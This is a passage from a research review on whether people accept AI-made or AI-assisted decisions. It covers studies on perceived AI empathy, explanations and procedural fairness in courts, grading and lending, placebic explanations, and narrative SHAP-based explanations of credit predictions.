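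Other research also finds that AI can write text that people rate as empathic. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) reviewed eight studies that measured empathy and found that AI replies were generally at least as empathic as physicians' replies. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that observers rated AI responses to personal experiences as more compassionate than human ones, even when they knew which was which. This held when the humans were trained crisis responders. Knowing that a text comes from AI reduces its perceived empathy but does not necessarily erase its advantage over human writing.

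People may nonetheless avoid a source whose responses they would rate highly. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died. Participants then chose whether to read a human or an AI response, and always received the kind they chose. In the first three studies, they chose the human response 57 to 62 percent of the time, yet they rated the AI responses as more empathic and said these made them feel more heard.

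The AI advantage was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate research assistants wrote the human responses. It fell to about 0.2 when the researchers used human responses selected for quality. Participants also rated only the responses they had chosen to read, so those who picked AI for a given situation may have been inclined to like its response. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the investment experiments.

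These experiments concern advice and emotional support. Someone who finds an AI system's condolences moving has not thereby agreed to let it decide anything.

### A pupil's grade and a child's illness

Zhang and colleagues studied how people judge a decision that directly affects them. They asked 250 seventh-graders at a Chinese school to imagine that they had scored 6 out of 10 on a set of math exercises. Some read that their regular math teacher had graded the work and others that an AI system had. In half of the classes, pupils also read that they had lost four points for skipping steps and leaving out key derivations.

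The pupils' acceptance of the grade averaged 4.48 on a seven-point scale when it came from the teacher and 3.47 when it came from AI. They also thought the teacher's grade was fairer. These results are the opposite of those from the six earlier experiments on unfavorable decisions, and they occurred even though the task had fairly clear rules, which might make personal treatment seem unimportant.

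An explanation raised acceptance of both grades, but it also widened the gap in perceived fairness between the teacher's grade and the AI system's. On a five-point scale, the teacher's fairness rating rose from 3.17 without an explanation to 3.99 with one, while the AI system's rose only from 2.86 to 3.11, even though the reason for the deduction was the same in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that pupils see AI grading as cold and that an explanation draws attention to the contrast with a caring teacher. But they did not measure perceived empathy, and there are other possible reasons. The pupils knew their teacher, who had authority over them and had seen their previous work. The experiment also assigned one whole class to each of the four conditions, so an effect of the condition cannot be separated from a difference between classes, such as one class liking its math teacher more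 than another did.

Parents' accounts show more fully what people think AI lacks. *Between Hope and Skepticism* (Shamsi, Namnabati and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 parents of chronically ill children and 15 healthcare providers in rural Iran. Many families lived hours from a specialist, and one mother said she had to sell produce or borrow money to pay for a trip to the city hospital. These parents had strong reasons to welcome AI, and many did. They wanted warnings before a child's breathing got worse, medication reminders, and emergency instructions to follow until they reached a clinic.

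The parents did not want AI to make serious decisions. One mother said she needed a real doctor for these decisions, one who could see and understand her child's unique needs. Another worried that doctors who relied on AI would lose their personal connection with families, and said trust was "about feeling heard." A father said his doctor understood both his symptoms and his fears.

Some parents thought AI could comfort them. One mother imagined an emergency chatbot as having "the doctor's calm voice in my pocket," and another expected early warnings to bring peace of mind. But the parents objected to a machine taking over judgments that could affect a child's life. Shamsi and colleagues interpret this as a demand for human responsibility as well as empathy. The interviews cannot show how common these views are or whether a parent would reject a correct recommendation.

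### What might narrow the gap

If people reject AI decisions because AI seems cold, making it sound warmer may help. *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support* (2026) compared two versions of a system that uses phone and fitness-tracker data to predict whether someone is intoxicated with cannabis. Both used the same prediction model, but one also estimated users' emotions from their messages and facial expressions, and gave more detailed, supportive explanations to those who seemed stressed or uncertain. The 33 participants rated this version's trustworthiness at 7.85 out of 10, compared with 5.91 for the basic version.

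Warmth may not have been responsible. The adaptive version also put technical output into plain language, and participants rated its explanations as clearer. Many participants had little or no clinical experience. Some reported that the system was so supportive that it failed to address their question.

A warmer system could also make mistakes harder to reject. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI*, point out that the study measured trust but not whether users made better decisions. They propose giving people correct and incorrect advice in both empathic and neutral language, and recording their judgments before and after. If warmth helps people understand the advice, they should accept more of the correct advice and reject more of the incorrect, but if it only persuades them, they may accept more of both. In *Authors' Reply* (2026), Bae, Zhang and colleagues,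 who ran the original study, agree that emotional communication should not increase acceptance indiscriminately.

Research on tone gives little reason to expect a large effect on decisions. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025), participants saw an AI explanation in a neutral tone and then, in most groups, the same explanation in another tone. Changing to a formal, authoritative, casual or humorous tone had no reliable overall effect on 215 people's estimates of defendants' risk of reoffending. Tone also had no overall effect on how much people wanted to see a film. It did affect opinions on controversial questions such as whether zoos should exist, where the effect of the humorous tone differed from that of the neutral, formal and authoritative ones.

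None of these tones was meant to be empathetic, so the experiments do not rule out an effect of warmth. But Okoso and colleagues cite a study of home healthcare triage that compared a rational with an empathetic AI agent and found no significant difference in the effect of their advice. Reactions to tone varied widely. One participant in the reoffending experiment found the casual tone more human and trustworthy, while another thought it inappropriate for such a serious subject.

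Hiding AI's involvement would probably work better than changing its tone. In Ruben and colleagues' experiment, people gave the highest empathy ratings to ChatGPT's replies when they believed a physician had written them. Outside an experiment, this would win acceptance by deceiving people about something they care about. Schenk notes that critics call the strategic use of humanlike cues "humanwashing," and that the European Union's AI Act prohibits deceptive manipulation.

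Disclosing AI use can also lower people's opinion of the person who uses it. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a portrayed physician as less empathic, competent and trustworthy if the description mentioned any use of AI, even for administration, and they were less willing to make an appointment. Empathy ratings fell modestly, from 4.00 points to between 3.72 and 3.82, depending on how the physician used AI.

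Putting a person in front of an AI decision is probably not enough to make it seem more empathetic. In Reis and colleagues' first study, advice labeled as the joint work of a physician and AI received the same empathy and reliability ratings as advice labeled as AI alone. The joint label was accurate, since a physician had edited text from ChatGPT. Collaboration may still improve the text. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), 30 healthcare professionals rated explanations about end-of-life care. They gave high empathy scores to about 85 percent of the AI drafts that a physician had revised, and to about 43 percent of the texts written by physicians or AI alone.

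Trust may depend on whether a human has the final say. Reis and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted combined human and AI advice much more when they were assured that humans would remain the decision-makers. This fits the Iranian parents' wish for a doctor who takes responsibility, and perhaps the bank customers' greater comfort when a human was involved.

But a person who can overrule an AI system can also overrule it when it is right, as the arbiters did in the British screening study. Schenk mentions early research in medical diagnosis in which humans working with AI did worse than AI alone, and other research in which people blamed the AI system for a team's moral failures. Oversight also takes time. A nurse in Shamsi and colleagues' study expected that staff would have to monitor the AI tools and explain every decision to worried families.

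### Whether simulated empathy counts

Wenger and colleagues describe two positions on empathy from AI. The first is that AI cannot share a person's experience or be moved to relieve their suffering, so its expressions of empathy are fake and possibly deceptive. The second is that if the person feels comforted and validated, it matters less whether the AI felt anything.

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (2024) argues that the value of empathy does not depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is valuable whether or not the child thinks it is genuine, and therapy can help people who distrust psychologists. The paper therefore argues against dismissing AI empathy because people currently see it as inauthentic. This argument also raises a problem for the recipient-focused view, because if people can fail to recognize real empathy, they can also feel understood when nobody has understood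 them.

When an AI system makes a decision about someone, it also matters whether the apparent empathy influenced the outcome. Suppose a lender uses a language model to write a kind letter to an applicant it has refused. The letter may make the refusal easier to bear. But the letter misleads her if it implies that the lender considered why she fell behind on her payments when its decision system used only her payment record. She may then accept a refusal she had good reason to challenge.

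A system with no feelings could still take an applicant's illness or job loss into account and change its decision. This would answer the objection that AI ignores particular circumstances, but not the objection that a judge must be able to feel. It also would not settle who is responsible for the decision. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (2026) argues that a system can acknowledge distress without posing as a clinician with feelings, and that patients must be able to identify a responsible professional when advice calls for clinical judgment.

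An extension of Schenk's experiment could test which complaint matters more to people by comparing an AI judge that considers motives but feels nothing with one that feels sympathy that never affects its verdict. If people preferred the first, designers could address much of the objection by giving systems better information about each case. If they preferred the second, better information would do little to make an AI judge acceptable, even if it made the verdicts more accurate.

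## How explanations affect fairness and acceptance

People who lose a court case or are refused a loan often cannot tell whether the decision was correct, but they can judge how the decision-maker treated them, and this affects whether they accept the result. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how someone reached a decision, apart from its outcome. An explanation may make the process seem fairer without changing the decision.

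### Fair procedures and unwelcome outcomes

Following the psychologist Tom Tyler, researchers usually distinguish four components of procedural justice. Voice is the chance to give one's side before the decision. Neutrality means applying the same rules to everyone, based on relevant facts. Respect means treating people politely and taking their rights and concerns seriously. Having trustworthy motives means sincerely wanting to do what is right for the people affected. A judge can meet all four standards and still rule against someone.

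There are two main accounts of why a fair procedure makes a loss easier to accept. The first is that a careful and impartial process is more likely to reach the right answer, so someone who cannot check the answer can reasonably judge it by the process. The second is that people take respectful treatment as a sign that the institution regards them as full members of the community, and they value this even when they lose.

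If people care about procedure because it is evidence of whether a decision is good, an explanation should make them more willing to accept an AI decision only if it contains good reasons to think the system is reliable. If they care about procedure as a sign of their standing, the effort to explain may be enough, even if they learn little from the explanation.

Among 483 litigants at hearings in a Dutch district court, those who thought the procedure was fairer also trusted judges more, and this association was stronger when outcomes were relatively unfavorable. This fits both accounts, since people who win need less reassurance of either kind. But the data are correlational, so some litigants may have found the hearing fair because they already trusted judges.

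People still care about the result when the procedure is fair. In an online experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer varied how transparent an AI system was and whether its decision about allocating resources was favorable. A favorable outcome was the strongest predictor of perceived fairness, trust and acceptance.

Procedure also affects how fair AI judges seem compared with human ones. In two experiments, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* found that people see proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than proceedings before a human. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave litigants a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues' grading experiment, in which Chinese pupils were given a reason for lost points but no chance to reply, showed the opposite pattern. The reason improved the teacher's fairness rating much more than the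 AI system's.

### Losing a case in an AI-assisted court

In July 2025, the Ministry of Justice published a three-year plan for using AI across the justice system in England and Wales. The Nuffield Foundation says AI is spreading through the system faster than anyone can independently evaluate its effects on the public. Some judges, lawyers and people who represent themselves use it informally.

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested whether explanations would help people accept unfavorable court decisions made with the help of AI, according to UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine receiving such a decision. One group read a process explanation, which described how the AI system worked. Another read an outcome explanation, which described how the system had reached its recommendation.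 A third group received no explanation.

Both explanations increased trust. On a seven-point scale, cognitive trust rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and affective trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the process explanation and to 4.33 with the outcome explanation.

The rise in cognitive trust is large, nearly a quarter of the length of the scale, but it only took people from distrust to roughly neutral. If the scales ran from 1 to 7, affective trust stayed below the midpoint of 4 even with an explanation. Average intention to appeal stayed above the midpoint in all three groups, so people still leaned toward appealing after reading why they had lost.

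The two explanations reduced the intention to appeal by similar amounts, although they contain very different information. A description of how a system works can be the same for every litigant and gives nobody a specific reason to think the court decided their own case correctly. The similar reductions suggest that participants were responding to something besides the grounds for the ruling.

The researchers found that explanations built trust by making the process seem fairer, and that perceived respect accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that explanations "signal that the court respects people's need to understand" what is happening to them.

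Percentages like these usually come from a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that runs through some intermediate factor and a part that does not. In the simplest version:

share carried by respect = (effect of explanation on respect × effect of respect on trust) ÷ total effect of explanation on trust

A share of 61 to 72 percent of the 1.40-point rise in cognitive trust would be about 0.85 to 1.0 points. If researchers assign explanations at random, they can be confident about the first effect in the formula. The second is less certain because perceived respect is self-reported. An explanation might make the AI system seem competent, and people who trust it for that reason might then rate the court as more respectful. Researchers could test this by attaching the same explanation to a courteous letter for some participants and a dismissive one for others.

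Imagined cases work well for testing whether explanations change people's judgments, because all participants can face the same loss and differ only in what they read about it. But they are poor predictors of how many people would appeal. Real litigants know the facts of their own case, so they may notice mistakes in an explanation that experiment participants could not detect. They must also consider legal costs, deadlines and their lawyer's advice. And in the investment experiments by Musso and Kappes, what people said about AI advisers poorly predicted how they responded to the advice.

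The scenario also involved a court that used AI, and participants could trust the court. Explanations might help less with a system like the one in Schenk's experiment, which convicts people without human involvement.

### Explanations that nurses liked but did not act on

For *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues built a system that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, such as giving a particular nurse the day off when a shift has too many staff. Sixteen employees of one hospital (12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses) each accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without.

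Participants mostly liked the explanations. Of their comments about explanations, 32 were positive, 13 neutral and 4 negative. Eleven found the explanations of the advice meaningful and useful, and five said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. One said they "would definitely need" the explanations.

Yet they accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without. Their confidence in their decisions was also almost the same (5.75 and 5.69 on a seven-point scale), as were their scores on a trust questionnaire. The nurses and managers praised the explanations in conversation, but neither their questionnaire answers nor their choices changed measurably, so the contrast with the Dublin study is not simply between ratings and behavior.

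Participants also wore eye-tracking glasses. With explanations on the screen, the typical share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8 to 23.7 percent, and the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2 to 63.5 percent. Rollwagen and colleagues infer that people relied on the explanations for reassurance instead of checking the plan themselves. This is plausible, but reading extra text lowers the share of time spent on everything else, and the total time participants spent looking at the plan did not reliably change.

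Acceptance may have stayed the same for several reasons. With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Three participants did not notice the explanations. The explanations were very short, such as "reduction of overstaffing." The screen already showed how many staff were on each shift and which rules the plan broke, so an experienced manager could have worked out the reason for most suggestions without help.

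Rollwagen and colleagues counted how many suggestions people accepted, so their unchanged average could also hide an improvement. If explanations had led participants to accept one more good suggestion and one fewer bad one, the average would have stayed the same.

Another part of the study showed that being open about a system's uncertainty can reduce people's confidence in their own decisions. The system also forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. When it showed the uncertainty of its forecasts as a shaded band, participants' average confidence was 3.94, compared with 5.00 when they saw the forecast alone. Many misread the band, judging uncertainty by its highest point instead of its width.

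### Explanations with no content

Rollwagen and colleagues compare the way participants used the explanations to the effect of placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but add no information about the decision. The idea comes from an experiment that Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978, in which someone asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier. "Because I have to make copies" is a placebic reason, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. People tended to accept such reasons when the favor was small.

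To detect this effect, an experiment needs three groups, which receive no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. The total effect of explaining is then the sum of two differences:

real − none = (placebic − none) + (real − placebic)

The first difference on the right is the effect of receiving any explanation, and the second is the effect of its content. An experiment that compares only real explanations with none, as the Dublin study did, cannot separate the two effects. The study could have included a placebic group, who would have read that the system reached its recommendation by analyzing the information in the case. If that group's trust had also risen to about 4.2, the content of the real explanations would have added almost nothing to trust.

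Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the ages at which retirees should start claiming US Social Security benefits, given their lifespans and other facts. After each of ten practice problems, participants saw the best answer. One group saw nothing more. A second group also read placebic text from an AI agent, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." For the same problem, a third group read an actionable explanation: people with long lifespans should file later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more problems without help.

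| Explanation during practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People given actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors on the test than people given placebic ones, which contain no useful information. They also earned higher bonuses for accuracy than people given placebic explanations or none. Placebic explanations were no better than none, but people who read them were just as satisfied with the AI agent as people who read actionable ones. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from satisfaction surveys whether an explanation has helped anyone understand.

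The experiment does not show that empty explanations are reassuring. The group with no explanations could not rate the agent, because it had told them nothing. When all three groups rated the practice session, the placebic group was not significantly more satisfied than the group with no explanations. Participants were also learning a task rather than deciding whether to accept an AI system's decision.

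Other experiments that Shymanski and colleagues review measured outcomes closer to acceptance. In one, people trusted a system that recommended healthy choices as much when it gave placebic explanations as when it gave real ones. In another, placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. But in a test with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the AI system, meaningful and meaningless versions affected people's confidence differently. Users can sometimes tell that an explanation is empty, perhaps especially when they can compare it with the image.

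The source of an empty explanation also seems to matter. Shymanski and colleagues describe a study in which placebic explanations increased trust when people thought a human had provided them, but not when they thought a machine had. In a study of online moderation, placebic explanations made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. This would make sense if explanations work partly as a courtesy, since people may doubt that a machine can be courteous. It may also help explain why the pupils gave their teacher more credit than the AI system for giving the same reason. A court that explains its use of AI could benefit, because people may attribute the courtesy to the court.

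Langer and colleagues proposed that people examine a reason carefully only when something prompts them to, such as a large inconvenience. Because losing a real court case is a very large inconvenience, litigants may be harder to satisfy with an empty explanation than participants who only imagine losing.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on language models instead of people, and included a placebic control. The models judged predictions of a household's electricity use, sometimes with an explanation that the same model or another one had written. Earlier research had rated such explanations highly for plausibility and coherence. The explanations did not make the models more accurate on any of five tasks, but did make them more confident. The control showed that the presence of text caused the added confidence, whatever the text said.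 This is weak evidence about human readers, because language models may not respond to text as people do. It is a stronger warning to developers who use language models to check whether their explanations are useful.

### The chance to contest a decision

An explanation can show respect and neutrality, but it does not give people a voice. Participants in workshops that Woodruff and colleagues held in late 2019 wanted more than an explanation. They thought AI was good at mechanical tasks, but that it followed criteria rigidly and was largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgments. The researchers introduced the term "negotiability" for the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around a system.

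A loan officer might approve an applicant who narrowly fails the income test but is about to start a better job. The applicant may understand exactly why the rules exclude her and still want someone to make an exception. A better explanation would not satisfy that wish, and might strengthen it by showing her how close she came.

The workshops concerned hypothetical systems and took place when few participants thought of AI decisions as part of daily life, but later research also suggests that people value being able to challenge a decision. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which the chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. One possible reason is that an overseer may never hear from the person concerned. In the research that Reis and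 colleagues cite, however, people trusted AI advice more if humans kept the final say, although trust in advice and the perceived fairness of a procedure are different measures.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) suggests that people may accept a less accurate system if they can question it. Participants in a loan approval game worked with two AI systems, one about 90 percent accurate and the other about 65 percent. They received no explanation, a list of important factors, a more detailed explanation, or an interactive one they could query. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation and 4.22 with the interactive one. Sunny also reports that participants often treated "understandable" decisions as "fair", and were more accepting of even the less accurate system if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it.

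This evidence is very thin, because there were only 15 participants for four kinds of explanation. Sunny gives no figures for the claims about fairness and tolerance of errors, which appear only in the discussion of the results, so they are best treated as a hypothesis. If larger studies support it, the chance to ask questions would be making people more willing to accept a system that is wrong about a third of the time, which is a problem for anyone who wants acceptance to depend on accuracy.

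Being able to question a system is also different from being able to change its decision. Participants in Sunny's game could explore the reasons for a recommendation, while an applicant with a right of appeal can correct a mistaken income figure and get a different decision. Appeals can make decisions both more accurate and more acceptable, but explanations can do both only if someone acts on them.

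Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that researchers have wrongly treated explanations as ends in themselves, and should study how explanations affect perceived fairness in relation to people's right to contest decisions. This requires what Yurrita calls process-centric explanations, which include the reasons for developing and deploying the system. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to argue that the lender should not be using such a system at all, and an account of how it weighed her income would not help her do so.

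The process explanation in the Dublin study described how the AI system worked, which is narrower than what Yurrita has in mind. The two also suggest different standards of success. UCD Smurfit School presents the lower intention to appeal as a benefit, but if explanations exist partly to support appeals, a good one should make people more likely to appeal when they have strong grounds and less likely when they don't. An average across all participants cannot show this. Researchers could test for it by adding a detectable mistake to some of the imagined rulings and checking whether explanations reduced appeals only against the sound ones.

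### When explanations change behavior

An explanation is more likely to change what people do if it gives them new information they can use in their decision. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 236 people who estimated house prices with the help of an AI system. One group saw only the system's predictions, while a second group also saw scores for how much each feature of the house had mattered to the prediction.

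The other two groups received counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the prediction to change. A point counterfactual gives one alternative. For example, it might state that the predicted price would have passed a certain level if the house had 20 more square meters. An interval counterfactual gives a range of values for each feature, which shows more about how the system behaves.

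In the last part of the experiment, participants chose whether to let the AI system predict each price or estimate it themselves. Those who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the system significantly more often than those who had seen no explanations. Feature scores and point counterfactuals made no significant difference. The interval group had also made more accurate estimates earlier, when they could see the system's predictions. People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the system more often probably helped.

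Interval counterfactuals did not, however, help people predict what the system would say about a new house, so people seem to have gained confidence in the system without learning to imitate it. The effect on reliance disappeared when Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten facts about each house, and all four groups then chose the AI system most of the time. When people know they are missing information, they may have enough reason to defer without any explanation.

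An AI recommendation can also improve decisions without much help from an explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people judged the fat content of food. Those who received AI recommendations, with or without explanations, answered correctly 72 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who worked alone. Explanations raised the AI system's helpfulness rating from 3.26 to 3.78. Evaluators who relied on this rating could credit the explanations with a benefit that came mostly from the recommendations.

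Prior experience affects how people respond to explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports how often people who had answered wrongly switched to an AI system's correct answer. People with no experience of AI switched 76.7 percent of the time when the system gave a written explanation, compared with their average of 51.0 percent across all the formats tested. Written explanations made little difference to people with experience of AI, who switched 51.1 percent of the time, compared with their average of 47.1 percent. The nurse managers were experienced in scheduling, not AI, but they too may have had less use for a written explanation than newcomers would.

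However, an explanation can change people's behavior without giving them good reasons. When the AI system's answer was wrong but came with a written explanation, the same inexperienced participants switched to it 73.3 percent of the time. In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022), explanations made people revise their answers more, but the quality of the explanations did not necessarily matter. People who worked with a poor AI system were more sensitive to the quality of its explanations. This suggests that bad predictions can prompt people to read explanations more closely, as Langer and colleagues thought a large inconvenience would.

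## Explanations told as stories

Most of the explanations in these experiments were lists of factors or brief reasons. Some researchers think people would understand AI decisions better, and accept them more readily, if the explanations were stories. A descriptive explanation lists the factors behind an output and their weights, while a narrative explanation describes how those factors caused the output. For example, a lender giving a descriptive explanation could tell a rejected applicant that the length of her loan counted +0.22 toward rejection and her income −0.08. In a narrative explanation, the lender could tell her that she wanted much longer to repay than most borrowers do, and that her good income did not make up for it.

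### Fisher's two tests of a story

In articles from 1984 and 1985, the communication scholar Walter Fisher argued that people persuade each other mainly through stories. Dewey (2021), in *Narrative paradigm*, contrasts this with the "rational paradigm," the view, going back to Aristotle, that evidence and clear reasoning persuade people. In Dewey's example, a parent who wants a teenager to stay in school could present charts of dropout rates or talk about an uncle who left school and now struggles to find work. Fisher would expect the story about the uncle to be more convincing.

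Fisher thought that people test a story for coherence and fidelity. Coherence is whether the story is consistent. A story fails this test if, for instance, someone in it suddenly acts out of character. Fidelity is whether the story seems true given the hearer's own experience. A First Look, a textbook site, also describes fidelity as a judgment that shared values can influence belief and action.

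University of Minnesota Libraries' *Storytelling* points out that people apply the same two tests to fiction and nonfiction: whether the story is coherent and whether it rings true. A hiring director listening to a job applicant therefore does much the same thing as someone watching a fantasy film. But a story can pass both tests without being true, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain AI decisions with stories. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that its model marked her down for changing jobs often. The story is coherent, and it rings true if she has changed jobs often, but the model may have ignored her job history. An explanation of an AI decision therefore has to meet a third standard, faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the model actually did.

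In a related objection to Fisher, Dewey notes that if each hearer decides what is credible, a story's credibility varies with the hearer's education, religion or paranoia, and that whole societies have believed stories that led them to persecute people. A First Look also criticizes Fisher's tests for leaving little room for people to be swayed by something unfamiliar. If an accurate model relies on a pattern that nobody expected, a faithful account of that pattern could fail the fidelity test because it is surprising.

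Fisher's defenders reply that people think in stories, including when they try to make sense of harm. Fisher also argued on democratic grounds that relying on data and expertise leaves decisions to experts. A rejected applicant can judge a story about herself even though she cannot audit a statistical model.

### From a model's output to a story

Many systems that write such stories start from SHAP values (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divide a prediction among the features that went into it. They use a method from game theory for sharing out the proceeds of joint work. Suppose a lender's model predicts the risk that an applicant will not repay. On average it predicts 30 percent, but for one applicant, who has a high income and wants a long loan, it predicts 44 percent. The model's prediction depends on which of these two facts it has:

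| Facts available to the model | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Income only | 0.20 |
| Loan length only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.44 |

Adding the loan length raises the prediction by 0.20 if it comes first (from 0.30 to 0.50) and by 0.24 if it comes second (from 0.20 to 0.44). Its SHAP value is the average, +0.22. Adding the income lowers the prediction by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.06 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is −0.08. The starting prediction plus the two SHAP values equals the final prediction (0.30 + 0.22 − 0.08 = 0.44).

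With more features, the calculation averages over every order in which they could be added. In the general formula, which Lukassen and colleagues give in a slightly different notation, the SHAP value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that does not include i, |S| is its size, and f is the model's prediction from the features in brackets. The sum covers every possible S. With two features, both weights are one half, as in the example.

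A SHAP value describes the model's calculation. It does not show why people with long loans default more often, or whether this applicant would repay a shorter loan.

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) introduced XAIstories, a method that turns SHAP values into text. A model may use dozens of features, and SHAP gives each one a value, so the method keeps only the features with values furthest from zero. It then gives a language model (originally GPT-4) a description of the data, an explanation of SHAP values, the prediction and a table of the applicant's values. The prompt specifies a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences, ending with a summary.

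*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) includes a later XAIstories prompt. The prompt instructs the language model to suggest why each feature counted as it did, and to try to "introduce external knowledge that you might have." The resulting reasons can turn a list of factors into a story, but the SHAP values contain no information about these reasons, which come from the language model's general knowledge.

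*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) uses a newer version that keeps the three largest values and adds the averages for accepted applicants. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated an explanation for a rejected applicant that included the model's estimate of a 70 percent likelihood of credit risk. The main reason was that the applicant wanted 48 months to repay, while approved applicants wanted about 18 on average. The second was a low checking account balance, and the applicant's credit history counted in their favor. The comparison with approved applicants is useful because it suggests what the applicant could change.

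### One credit decision told three ways

Cedro and Martens use the example of a 22-year-old woman who rents her home and wants to borrow 3,632 euros for a car to show how a description differs from a narrative. The table paraphrases and shortens the two texts.

| Form | Explanation |
|---|---|
| SHAP values | Credit amount +0.13, age −0.12, housing −0.04, purpose −0.03, sex −0.03 |
| Description | According to the model, the applicant is a good credit risk. Credit amount (3,632 euros) mattered most, at +0.13. Age (22) came next, at −0.12, followed by housing (rent), at −0.04, and so on. |
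| Narrative | The model starts with the amount, which points toward bad credit risk. Her age of 22 is the strongest counterweight. Renting eases the concern further, and the car and her sex help slightly. As a result, the model predicts good credit risk. |

The paper's caption calls this a prediction of high credit risk, but both texts give the prediction as good credit risk. The numbers fit the texts better, because in the narrative positive values push toward bad credit, and the five values add up to −0.09.

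The narrative is easier to follow than the description, but it contains little more information. It links the factors to the verdict but doesn't explain why any of them has the effect it does. For example, it doesn't explain why the model treats a 22-year-old renter as a safer borrower, which an applicant or loan officer would probably find strange.

The story also adds a sequence that the model did not follow. It describes the model looking at the amount first, then changing its assessment as it considers her age and housing. But SHAP values are parts of a sum, which is the same in any order, and each value is calculated by averaging over all possible orders of the features. The sequence makes the explanation readable, but it doesn't show how the model produced its prediction.

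### Measuring how story-like an explanation is

Cedro and Martens draw on linguistics and social science to identify four properties of a narrative explanation:

- **Continuous structure:** it has a beginning, middle and end, with words that connect them.
- **Cause-effect mechanisms:** it states what led to the prediction.
- **Linguistic fluency:** it reads naturally and avoids repetitive lists.
- **Lexical diversity:** it uses a varied vocabulary, with plenty of active verbs.

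They propose seven automatic measures of these properties. The simplest, the Continuous Structure Rate, tests whether the order of the sentences matters. It uses perplexity (PPL), a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The model goes through the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each token that comes next. Then:

PPL = exp(−average of ln(probability of each token))

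If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. A more predictable text has a lower perplexity. To get the Continuous Structure Rate, researchers shuffle the sentences and measure how much the perplexity rises:

Continuous Structure Rate = (PPL shuffled − PPL ordered) ÷ PPL ordered

Suppose shuffling a story raises its perplexity from 20 to 26. Its rate is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30. Shuffling a list might raise its perplexity only from 20 to 21, a rate of 0.05, because each item makes about as much sense in one place as in another.

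The difference is less clear in real texts. For the 22-year-old's loan, shuffling raised the narrative's perplexity from 15.10 to 22.89, a rate of 0.52, and the description's from 4.65 to 6.49, a rate of 0.40. These figures come from a single random shuffle of each text. A list can also score higher than a story. On data about reoffending and about strokes, explanations from a fill-in-the-blanks template had average rates of 0.15 and 0.24, slightly higher than the 0.13 and 0.22 for XAIstories. Cedro and Martens note that the templates' starting perplexity is so low that a small rise looks large as a percentage. Their seven measures together still ranked XAIstories above the templates.

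These measures test coherence at most. One measures how often 19 causal expressions, such as "because" and "therefore," appear, so a false reason raises the score as much as a true one. None tests Fisher's fidelity, which depends on the reader's experiences and concerns. The perplexities come from a language model, Llama 3.1, and Cedro and Martens leave it to future studies to test whether people understand high-scoring explanations better.

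### What readers gained from the stories

Martens and colleagues tested XAIstories in four surveys. In one, 66 members of the public each read two stories about predictions, for example that a student would fail mathematics. The readers found the story a convincing interpretation of the prediction in 93.2 percent of cases.

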